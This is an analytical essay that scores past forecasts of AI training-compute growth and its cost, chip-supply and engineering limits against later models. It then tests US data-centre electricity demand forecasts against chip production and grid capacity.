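Government: $200 billion ÷ $10 million = 20,000-fold growth, which takes 4.9 to 6.0 years

Companies would therefore stop keeping up with the trend between spring 2022 and early 2023, and the government between mid-2023 and mid-2024. If new hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four years, so Carey put its maximum duration at about ten years. He called these figures upper bounds and said the trend could end sooner, for example if AI proved less useful than expected.

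Carey's formula has a small error: it treats 0.97, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this makes his predicted dates three to six months earlier. A threefold error in his estimate of AlphaGo Zero's cost would move them by six to eight months.

Carey contrasted his dates with a prediction by Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Brockman had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. That prediction was wrong, since the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 130-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If it had doubled every 3.5 months, it would have grown about 400,000-fold.

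The trend ended, as Carey predicted, but not because developers ran out of money. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, the most for any publicly announced model at the time but only 0.2% of Carey's $20 billion ceiling for companies. The cost of leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while on Carey's figures the trend required five- to eightfold growth a year. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4, they would reach $20 billion around 2030 and $200 billion in late 2032.

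By then $20 billion may no longer be a sensible ceiling. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate it spends Carey's $20 billion in about six months, though on all of its work rather than on one training run. The most expensive single run as of July 2026 had cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

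No government has tested the $200 billion ceiling. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP as NASA received at the peak of the Apollo programme, would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 6,000 times GPT-4's compute. If training compute had doubled every 3.5 months after AlphaGo Zero, a run of that size would have taken place by mid-2023, which fits Carey's dates for the government.

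Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimates how much compute advanced AI might need by comparing it with brains and evolution, used a spending threshold close to Carey's. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* adopts Cotra's threshold, about 1% of US GDP or $233 billion for one run, and estimates that training costs grew 3.1-fold a year between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, costs would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to $233 billion in late 2030, or between late 2029 and mid-2033 across Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate. This growth is slower than Carey's, which puts the date too far in the future to score.

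### What a slowdown would mean for AI

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, accepted that the trend would soon end. He argued that OpenAI's finding was a reason for pessimism, because if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they thought. He expected progress to slow "pretty soon" and people to be disappointed by AI's achievements when it did. He gave no number or date, and presented this as the natural default reading rather than a firm forecast.

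*On AI and Compute* objected that developers might pass the computing power of the human brain before the trend stopped. Carey had worked out what that would involve. The median estimate for simulating a brain is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so simulating 18 years of a person's life would take about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He expected the largest run to reach this size by early 2022 if the trend held. Grok 4 came close in 2025, so the slowdown delayed this milestone by more than three years but didn't put it out of reach. (The milestone itself is very uncertain, since the estimates Carey used for the brain differ by a factor of more than 100 billion.)

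Garfinkel was right that growth in compute would slow, but the rest of his argument has held up less well, because GPT-3 and GPT-4, which did the most to persuade people that AI was advancing quickly, both came after that slowdown.

### Lohn and Musser's limit from cost

Lohn and Musser (2022) made the most detailed of these forecasts in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They extended the 3.4-month doubling trend and asked when cost, chip supply or engineering problems would break it.

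Their trend line for the largest training run reached 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021. A run of that size would have cost over $450 million at Google's advertised TPU prices. At constant prices, the largest run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022 and as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. Its cost would pass that of a year of the Apollo programme ($450 billion) in October 2024 and the entire US GDP in June 2026.

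Because the projected cost grows so quickly, cheaper computing would delay these dates only slightly. If the compute available for a dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP five months later, in November 2026, or in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Errors in the benchmarks would also make little difference. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's peak at 2.2% of GDP, while Epoch AI uses 0.8%, or $244 billion, but with the lower figure the cost would pass Apollo's peak only three months earlier.

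Lohn and Musser considered such spending very unlikely, so they expected the trend to break "within two to three years at the latest", if it hadn't already. The next table shows when their trend line reached the size of three models and when developers released those models.

| Model | Training compute | Trend line reached it | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | September 2019 | mid-2020 | 8 months |
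| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | June 2021 | March 2023 | 21 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | September 2022 | mid-2025 | 34 months |

The trend had already broken when Lohn and Musser wrote. They noted that GPT-3 had less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line gave for its release date, but they still described the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. Their figure for the growth between those two models, 600,000-fold in under eight years, works out to a doubling every 4.8 months. Grok 4 later had about a thousandth of the compute that the line gave for its release date.

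No known training run has cost $3.5 billion, the price of building the National Ignition Facility. But cost estimates for GPT-4 and later models include only the part of the hardware's life that the run used up, and xAI paid about twice the facility's price for the hardware in Colossus. Total investment in AI passed the cost of Apollo long ago. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* cites a Reuters estimate that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, compared with $250–300 billion for Apollo in today's money.

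### Their limit from chips

For chip supply, CSET's *AI and Compute* starts from Nvidia's share of all the graphics processors shipped in the second quarter of 2021:

123 million × 15.23% × 4 quarters ≈ 75 million Nvidia chips a year

75 million × 37% sent to data centres ≈ 28 million

28 million ÷ Nvidia's 80% of the market ≈ 35 million AI chips a year

If chips last three years, about 105 million are in service. Lohn and Musser assumed that each performs 163 trillion operations per second, a speed that researchers had measured on Nvidia's A100:

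105 million × 1.63 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3 years ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

If the trend continued, training one model in December 2025 would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that point only until December 2026.

The count of 28 million was much too high. Lohn and Musser assumed that data centres' share of Nvidia's chips was the same as their share of its revenue, 37%, but data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips, as they acknowledged in a footnote. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates that in early 2023 Nvidia was making the equivalent of about 1 million A100s a year. Because the trend is so fast, dividing the supply by 28 would bring the limit forward by only 16 months, to August 2024.

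Later growth in chip speed offset much of the error. At 40% utilisation, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do about 7.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three years, nearly half of what Lohn and Musser expected from 105 million slower chips. But developers did not come close to using the world's supply for one model, and training Grok 4 took only about 1/3,200 of Lohn and Musser's limit.

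### Their limit from engineering

Lohn and Musser thought the main obstacle might be the difficulty of making many chips work on one model, rather than money or chip supply. Nvidia and Microsoft trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model announced in 2021, on 4,480 GPUs. They ran eight copies on different data, and each copy was so large that they had to split it across 280 GPUs. At a large enough scale, the traffic between chips slows the calculation. Some experts doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips.

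CSET gave no date or maximum for this limit, but it calculated the compute for two future models. It defined "GPT-4" as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, which would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would take 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 83,000 GPUs running for a year, and cost over $2 billion. The real GPT-4 used about half the compute CSET calculated for its version and cost a fifth as much. Grok 4 used more compute than the 100-trillion-parameter model would have needed.

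Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than three times as many chips as Megatron-Turing used, and each chip was considerably faster, so developers overcame the traffic problem at this scale. These runs don't prove that anyone could train a model with 100 trillion parameters, because a developer can instead use the compute to train a smaller model on more data.

Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on large increases in compute, so they advised governments to invest in training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. That advice may be good for other reasons, but training compute kept growing. It increased about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, doubling in a little under six months on average.

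### A different history of the trend

In February 2022, a month after the CSET report, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which re-estimated past growth using 123 systems. OpenAI had used 15 for its original trend. They found that compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, trained by companies with big budgets. These models used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, but their compute doubled only about every ten months.

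This can explain OpenAI's result. Its data began with ordinary models and ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the very large ones, so a single line through them included the jump between the two groups. A rough calculation for the 62 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero shows how much the jump contributed:

Ordinary growth, doubling every 5.7 months: about 1,900-fold

One-time jump to very large models: about 100-fold

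Total: 1,900 × 100 = 190,000-fold

This jump accounts for most of the 300,000-fold growth that OpenAI measured. Spreading it evenly over the period makes it look like a faster doubling time, but a company can make such a jump only once.

The jump also explains why Alex Lyzhov made the opposite mistake in 2021. He argued that growth had stalled, on the grounds that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. His comparison started just after the jump, covered less than three years and implied a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues point out that both analyses used little data and assumed a single trend.

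The new growth rates greatly change when Lohn and Musser's limits would be reached. The table below starts from GPT-3's actual compute and keeps their prices, their estimate of chip supply and their assumption that GDP grows 3% a year.

| Limit | Lohn and Musser's date | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | October 2022 | late 2025 | 2029 |
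| Search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 | late 2026 | 2031 |
| One year of Apollo | October 2024 | 2029 | 2035 |
| Every AI chip for three years | December 2025 | 2031 | 2039 |
| US GDP | June 2026 | 2032 | 2040 |

The later dates are also much less certain. A forecaster can perhaps treat prices and chip supply as constant over four years, but over ten or fifteen years chips become faster, factories expand and companies' budgets grow, so the limits move. A tenfold error in chip supply shifts the date by 11 months if compute doubles every 3.4 months, and by nearly three years if it doubles every ten months. Lohn and Musser could ignore such errors only because they assumed extremely fast growth.

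Sevilla and colleagues based the ten-month doubling time on only 16 models, with an interval of roughly 8 to 17 months, and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. Later estimates were shorter. In 2024 CNAS, an American think tank, estimated that compute for the largest models doubled about every seven months and their cost every ten. Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling time of just over five months. A forecaster who relied on the ten-month figure in 2022 would have expected a model with Grok 4's compute around 2029, about four years later than it arrived.

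### Whether the limits stopped the trend

If the named limits had stopped the 3.4-month trend, the largest runs would have come close to them by the predicted dates. They did not:

| Limit on one run | When the trend would reach it | Largest known run by then | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Carey, companies) | 2022 to early 2023 | $40 million | 0.2% |
| $13.25 billion (Lohn and Musser) | May 2023 | $40 million | 0.3% |
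| $200 billion (Carey, government) | mid-2023 to mid-2024 | $40 million | 0.02% |
| 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP (Lohn and Musser, chips) | December 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.03% |

Growth therefore slowed, as Carey, Garfinkel, and Lohn and Musser predicted. Much of the apparent slowdown came from the one-time jump in OpenAI's data, and neither an absolute ceiling on spending nor the world's supply of chips caused growth to slow. All three forecasts were right that the trend couldn't last, though extending tenfold annual growth for long enough leads to that conclusion anyway.

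Spending did limit growth in a weaker sense, because developers could have spent far more but chose not to raise their budgets five- to eightfold every year. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million to train, less than Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Lohn and Musser suggested at the time that OpenAI had turned from training ever larger models to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes computer code. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slowing demand for the largest models and lists the cost of training and running them among the pressures against scaling. This limit depends on what developers expect to earn, so it can rise quickly when their customers start to pay more.

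### Limits that the industry passed

Two forecasts from 2023 went wrong in the other direction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, called the 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue "blistering" and started from about $16 billion a year in early 2023. At that rate, revenue would have reached about $73 billion a year by autumn 2026. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to late October 2026, up 110% in a year. That is equivalent to $430 billion a year, which the 50% path would not reach until early 2031, and means revenue had grown about 2.4-fold a year since early 2023.

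Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not present 50% growth as a ceiling. They used it to show how hard it would be to make enough chips for AI to do much of the world's work, and their 20-year forecast remains open. But they did attach probabilities to wafer production, which we can begin to check. They based Nvidia's 0.5% share on about 20,000 wafers a year out of 2 million, halved because some of its chips came from an older process. They then considered how many wafers a year AI chips might need by about 2038:

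| Wafers a year | Growth needed for 15 years | Chance of achieving it |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17% a year | 90% |
| 2 million | 36% a year | 50% |
| 20 million | 58% a year | 10% |
| 200 million | 85% a year | 5% |

Epoch AI later estimated that four chip designers used about 10% of the supply in 2025, which implies roughly 335,000 wafers. The industry therefore passed the lowest of these levels more than a decade early. Reaching 2 million wafers would take another sixfold increase and about 60% of the 2025 world supply, which would be much harder without new factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw room for hundredfold growth in 2023, but by 2025 only about tenfold remained.

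Their conversion from revenue to wafers has proved more accurate than their view of what counts as fast growth. They assumed about $800,000 of revenue per wafer. On that assumption, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in autumn 2025, about $205 billion a year, would imply 256,000 wafers. Nvidia's actual use was about 200,000 if it took 60% of the four designers' total, in line with its share of computing power.

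They also argued that a very large expansion was unlikely, partly because it was far outside the industry's plans, which tend to be self-fulfilling. Those plans can change quickly when a customer pays in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026, and that multiyear memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase.

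The other failed limit concerned memory speed. Asterisk's 2023 essay *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* noted that memory had become only 30 times faster in 20 years, while processors had become 90,000 times faster. It estimated that a six-month training run already spent about two and a half months moving data. If developers would accept no more than twice that time and memory kept improving at its old rate, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. On the existing trend, it would grow 631-fold by 2030.

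Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, so xAI passed the limit for 2040 in 2025. The essay acknowledged that faster stacked memory and better software might loosen the limit, and both have improved. Its larger problem was treating memory speed as a fixed resource for the whole training run. Each AI chip has its own memory, so doubling the number of chips also doubles the total rate at which they can read data. The chips still have to exchange results, but that depends on the network between them, not on memory speed. The essay also expected manufacturers to reach physical limits on transistor size around 2029 or 2030, which can't be checked yet.

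## Testing electricity demand forecasts against chip supply

A forecaster can also test a forecast of data centres' power demand by working out how many chips would draw that much power and whether the world's factories can make that many. If they can't, the power forecast is too high.

*Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (July 2025), by the consultancy London Economics International, applied this test to the forecasts of American utilities and grid operators. It concluded that for demand to reach those forecasts would take 90% of the world's new AI chips through 2030, which it called unrealistic. The report was written for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that fears utilities will build power plants and pipelines for data centres that never open, then charge other customers for them.

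### From gigawatts to chips

The consultants added up the published data-centre forecasts for areas that together have 77% of American generating capacity. Where a forecaster gave a range, the consultants took the low end. The total rises from just under 9 gigawatts in 2024 to 65 in 2030, an increase of about 57 gigawatts.

They then estimated how much power each chip adds to a data centre. They don't give the full calculation, but three inputs reproduce their results: 700 watts for each H100, 59% for the chips' share of the computing equipment's power, and 1.2 for the PUE.

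700 W ÷ 0.59 × 1.2 ≈ 1,424 W in 2023

They raised this by 3.04% a year, the rate at which power draw per square millimetre of silicon grew in Nvidia's data-centre chips between 2016 and 2024. On these figures, the forecast growth requires about 35 million chips over six years.

To estimate supply, London Economics International started with the 3.85 million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed output would grow by 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year through 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, or 10.7% a year on average. The next table reconstructs the result.

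| Year | Chips made | Power per chip | Power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.1 million | 1,512 W | 7.7 GW |
| 2026 | 5.6 million | 1,558 W | 8.7 GW |
| 2027 | 6.2 million | 1,605 W | 9.9 GW |
| 2028 | 6.8 million | 1,654 W | 11.2 GW |
| 2029 | 7.3 million | 1,704 W | 12.4 GW |
| 2030 | 7.8 million | 1,756 W | 13.8 GW |

The additions come to just under 64 gigawatts, close to the published 63. Meeting the American forecasts would take 57 of those 63 gigawatts, or about 90%. The consultants estimated that the United States actually accounts for slightly under half of world chip demand, noting that Nvidia earned 53% of its revenue outside the country in its 2025 fiscal year.

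### The growth rates behind the result

The growth rates in the test all describe chips in general, not AI chips specifically. The 19% and 11% are Deloitte's figures for total semiconductor industry sales, the 10% is IDC's forecast of revenue at contract chip factories, and the 7.6% is an industry association's projection of total wafer capacity. The consultants considered their 10.7% average generous because capacity had grown by only 6.1% a year over the past decade. The 6.1% also comes from a study of semiconductors in general, although CIO Dive reported it as the growth of AI chip manufacturing.

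AI chip output can grow much faster than the chip industry as a whole because AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers in 2025. If total wafer capacity grows by 7.6% a year for five years and the AI share rises from 10% to 30%, AI chip output grows more than fourfold, or 34% a year.

The consultants assumed much too little growth for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold that year need 14 to 18 gigawatts, about twice the 7.7 in the table and at least as much as the table gives for 2030. The consultants' starting level was reasonable. Their figures imply 12 gigawatts for the chips of 2023 and 2024 together, and Epoch AI's imply 9 to 12 for all chips sold by the end of 2024.

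Correcting that one year changes the conclusion. If we start from the measured 14 to 18 gigawatts and keep the consultants' growth rates for later years, the world's chips could support 116 to 149 gigawatts of new demand by 2030. The American forecasts would amount to 38–49% of that, within the share the consultants thought the country could get.

Better evidence was available in July 2025. TSMC had more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, and RAND had published its projection of 327 gigawatts in January 2025.

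London Economics International held the size of a chip constant, so its "chip" is a fixed area of silicon, like IDC's B300-equivalent, and a Blackwell would count as roughly two. This makes growth of 3% a year in power per chip easier to defend, even though a B300 draws twice as much power as an H100. It also means the chip counts in the table can't be compared with sales figures, so the comparison above uses gigawatts.

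### Duplicate requests

The consultants also argued that data-centre developers request power for the same project from several utilities. This argument doesn't depend on chip supply, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

A developer can usually build a data centre in two or three years, while power plants and transmission lines often take longer. Asking a utility for a connection costs little, and the developer signs a binding contract only after learning what the connection will cost and when it will be ready. Developers therefore have reason to apply in several places and build wherever power comes first. Stephen Bennett, a manager at PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, said that data-centre companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations". According to parties in a federal regulatory case, PJM has no way to check whether two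 utilities have counted the same project.

Estimates of how much this inflates demand vary widely. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs a grid software company, told Utility Dive that utilities receive five to ten times as many requests as there will be data centres, CIO Dive reports. The president of a shale gas producer expected only 10% of announced projects to go ahead. Both figures are impressions from people in the industry, neither of whom gave a count.

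According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential*, the utility AEP Ohio's queue of data-centre requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13 after it imposed additional requirements on applicants in 2025. The 17 gigawatts that dropped out probably included some duplicate requests, speculative projects and perhaps some serious ones that couldn't meet the new terms.

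When forecasting demand, however, many utilities scale down each request in their queue according to how likely the project is to go ahead. Suppose a developer plans one 300-megawatt data centre and applies to three utilities (the numbers are invented). If each utility assumes a one-in-three chance that the data centre will be built in its area, their forecasts correctly add up to 300 megawatts, but if each assumes a 60% chance, they add up to 540. Duplicate requests therefore inflate the national total only when utilities overestimate their chances of getting the project.

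London Economics International acknowledged that utilities increasingly make such adjustments, but thought they had too little experience of cancelled projects to make them accurately. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, likewise point to a lack of historical data on these customers. Utilities may also have little reason to be sceptical, because many earn a regulated return on what they build. Regulators can refuse to let them recover the cost of imprudent investments, which reduces the incentive to build but doesn't remove it.

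Utilities published no detailed rebuttal in the trade press when the study appeared. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, summarised the findings for its members without disputing them. Some large customers share the concern about overbuilding. In 2024, Microsoft urged Georgia's regulator to base near-term decisions mainly on mature projects with firm commitments.

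Underestimating electricity demand can cause problems such as blackouts, but overestimating it can also do damage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of the Pacific Northwest, where planners extrapolated 7% annual growth in demand and began five nuclear plants to meet it. Demand did not grow as forecast, only one plant was finished, and in 1983 the public agency building them announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds.

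### Other checks on the utilities' forecasts

In November 2025 the consultancy Grid Strategies compared utility forecasts with several outside estimates in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). Utilities expected peak demand to grow by 166 gigawatts by 2030, with data centres accounting for about 90 gigawatts of that growth. Three years earlier, the five-year forecast for growth across all customers had been 24 gigawatts.

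One outside estimate, from the investment bank TD Cowen, projected 65 gigawatts of new demand by 2030 from expected chip shipments, the same kind of evidence the London study used. A database of planned data centres listed projects totalling about 60 gigawatts. Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities had probably overstated data-centre growth by roughly 25 gigawatts, or about 40%. This is far smaller than the five- to tenfold excess Atkinson described, as we would expect if utilities already discount most of the requests they receive.

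Even 25 gigawatts may overstate the excess in the utilities' forecasts. TD Cowen made its projection in May 2024, before IDC's revised shipment forecast raised Berkeley Lab's expected number of AI servers in 2028 by half. A similar increase would raise TD Cowen's projection from 65 gigawatts to about 97, above the utilities' total. The database also may not include every project. Wilson himself told Utility Dive that significant growth was likely to arrive as forecast.

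EPRI and Epoch AI estimated American AI demand from similar evidence and reached a very different result from London Economics International's. In August 2025 they projected that American AI data centre capacity would grow from 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. They assumed that the country would keep half of the world's AI capacity and used four growth rates to calculate a range for 2030, from 30 gigawatts if cloud companies' spending grows slowly to 70 if chip production expands rapidly.

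The assumed US share of the world's AI capacity affects the forecast almost as much as the choice of method. EPRI cites one dataset in which the United States has 75% of the computing power of large AI clusters, and an IEA estimate that the country uses 45% of the world's data-centre electricity. With 75% of the world's AI capacity, the United States would have had 7.5 gigawatts in 2025 and, at the same growth rates, would have 45 to 105 gigawatts in 2030. The researchers warned that none of these projections is robust evidence about the end of the decade, because most of them depend on investment continuing to grow quickly.

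### Requested, installed and average power

These comparisons mix several kinds of power, and the differences can be as large as the disagreements between forecasts. Suppose a developer requests a 100-megawatt connection (again, the site is invented):

Requested: 100 MW, including room for later expansion

Installed: 75 MW, the rated power of the chips and everything that supports them

Peak: 75 MW × 0.80 = 60 MW, because servers rarely reach their rating

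Average: 60 MW × 0.82 ≈ 49 MW, because demand varies during the day and year

The 0.80 is close to what tests of busy H100 servers have shown. The 0.82 is the load factor (average use divided by peak use) that the Virginia utility Dominion reported for its large data centres in 2024. The final result agrees with Berkeley Lab's assumption that data centres use half of their connection capacity on average.

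A count of chips gives only installed capacity, and confusing that with peak or average demand can distort a forecast considerably. Wilson and colleagues calculate that utilities' forecasts of peak demand and annual energy use imply a load factor of 96% for all new demand, while Duke Energy plans for 80% from new large customers. With a peak demand of 90 gigawatts, annual energy use would be 631 TWh at an 80% load factor and 757 TWh at 96%.

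A fair version of the chip test has to put supply and demand on the same basis. On the demand side, the 57 gigawatts cover only part of the country. If the remaining areas grow in proportion, the national figure is about 74 gigawatts. On the supply side, chips that replace worn-out ones don't add to demand, and the rest draw less than their rated power. If chips last five years, all those sold by the end of 2025 will have retired by the end of 2030. For sales that grow by 30% a year from 14 gigawatts in 2025, the calculation is:

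Sales from 2026 to 2030: 165 GW

Minus the stock at the end of 2024: 165 − 9 = 156 GW

At 80% of rated power: 156 × 0.80 ≈ 124 GW of added peak demand worldwide

The next table repeats this for other growth rates.

| Growth in chip sales after 2025, measured in power | Added peak demand worldwide, 2025–2030 | Share needed for 74 GW in the US | Half of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 GW | 152% | 24 GW |
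| 11–13% a year, as in the London study | 74 GW | 100% | 37 GW |
| 30% a year | 124 GW | 59% | 62 GW |
| 70% a year | 352 GW | 21% | 176 GW |

Under the stricter comparison, much of the case against the utilities' forecasts still holds if chip sales grow slowly. If sales grow at the London study's rates, American data centres would need every new AI chip in the world. If sales grow 30% a year, the data centres would need somewhat more than half, which is a large share but possible for a country that already has most of the largest AI clusters. The forecasts also include ordinary servers, which need no AI chips, so the true shares are a little lower.

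After allowing for better efficiency, the power needed by new chips has recently grown by about 80% a year, much faster than 30%. Chip supply would be inconsistent with the utilities' forecasts only if this growth slowed abruptly.

### When the grid runs out first

If chip production keeps growing quickly, electricity may become the tighter limit in the United States. RAND's *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025) warned that AI alone may need more than the grid's net capacity by 2030.

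A later RAND estimate starts with companies' plans to add 151 gigawatts of generating capacity to the grid and 149 gigawatts "behind the meter", meaning on customers' own sites. After allowing for failed projects, closures of old plants and generators that can't run at full power when needed, the researchers count only 82 gigawatts of net available capacity, with 33 on the grid and 49 behind the meter, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*

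Half of the world's new chips would need 62 gigawatts if sales grew by 30% a year and 176 gigawatts if they grew by 70%. If all the new capacity went to AI, it would meet the need in the first case but less than half of the need in the second. Other customers also want that capacity, and they account for about 76 of the 166 gigawatts of peak growth in the utilities' forecasts.

In June 2026 RAND estimated how much more capacity the country could gain by 2030 if the government and industry removed the main obstacles:

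| Obstacle | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow permits | 16–54 GW |
| Slow and costly grid connections | 65–130 GW |
| Underused transmission lines | 0–7 GW or more |
| Rules that restrict backup and on-site generation | 11–106 GW |
| Total | 92–297 GW |

The largest gains at the low end come from letting new power plants share grid connections that existing plants don't fully use. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) also emphasises reusing existing infrastructure. Backup generation has the widest range because it depends on how many owners take part. It mainly helps during emergencies and would not supply a data centre all year.

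The low and high totals are the sums of the four low and four high estimates. These extremes are more plausible than they would be if the reforms were independent, because RAND expects the reforms to reinforce one another. Adding even the low total to the 82 gigawatts would give 174 gigawatts, slightly more than all the peak growth that utilities expect. The grid also needs reserve capacity, so this would leave little to spare.

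Other estimates disagree about how tight the grid will be. The Niskanen Center's *The Arithmetic of Availability* projects that the grid will gain about 118 gigawatts of plant capacity by 2030, more than three times RAND's estimate for the grid alone, and that peak demand will grow by 103 to 197 gigawatts. Grid Strategies' *2025 LTRA Review* argues that the official reliability assessment for North America makes shortages look more likely than they are, because it combines low generation, low imports and high demand. Some of that demand comes from customers who have not committed, so duplicate requests can exaggerate projected shortages as well as demand forecasts.

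Factory capacity limits the supply of power as well as chips. When London Economics International wrote its study, the wait for a large Siemens gas turbine was three years, and GE Vernova had orders through 2028. The wait for large transformers averaged three years and was sometimes five. The head of NextEra Energy said a gas plant that had cost $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400. According to Utility Dive, the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects peak demand in Texas of up to 120 gigawatts by 2030. That is well above today's record but below the grid operator's forecast, because Ascend thinks developers can't build power plants fast enough to serve all the proposed data centres.

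The Belfer Center reports that where power is short, companies delay projects, buy directly from private producers or install rows of small gas generators, which are less efficient. Wilson and colleagues note that only 9% of the planned data centres tracked by the research firm Wood Mackenzie include their own generation, but these make up a third of the planned capacity. On-site plants still need turbines or engines from the same busy manufacturers.

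Companies can also build data centers abroad, which RAND describes as a risk for the United States. A shortage of American power would then change where the chips run, but not necessarily how many are in use. Power would limit AI's total electricity use before chip supply does only if it were scarce in most of the countries able to buy the chips.
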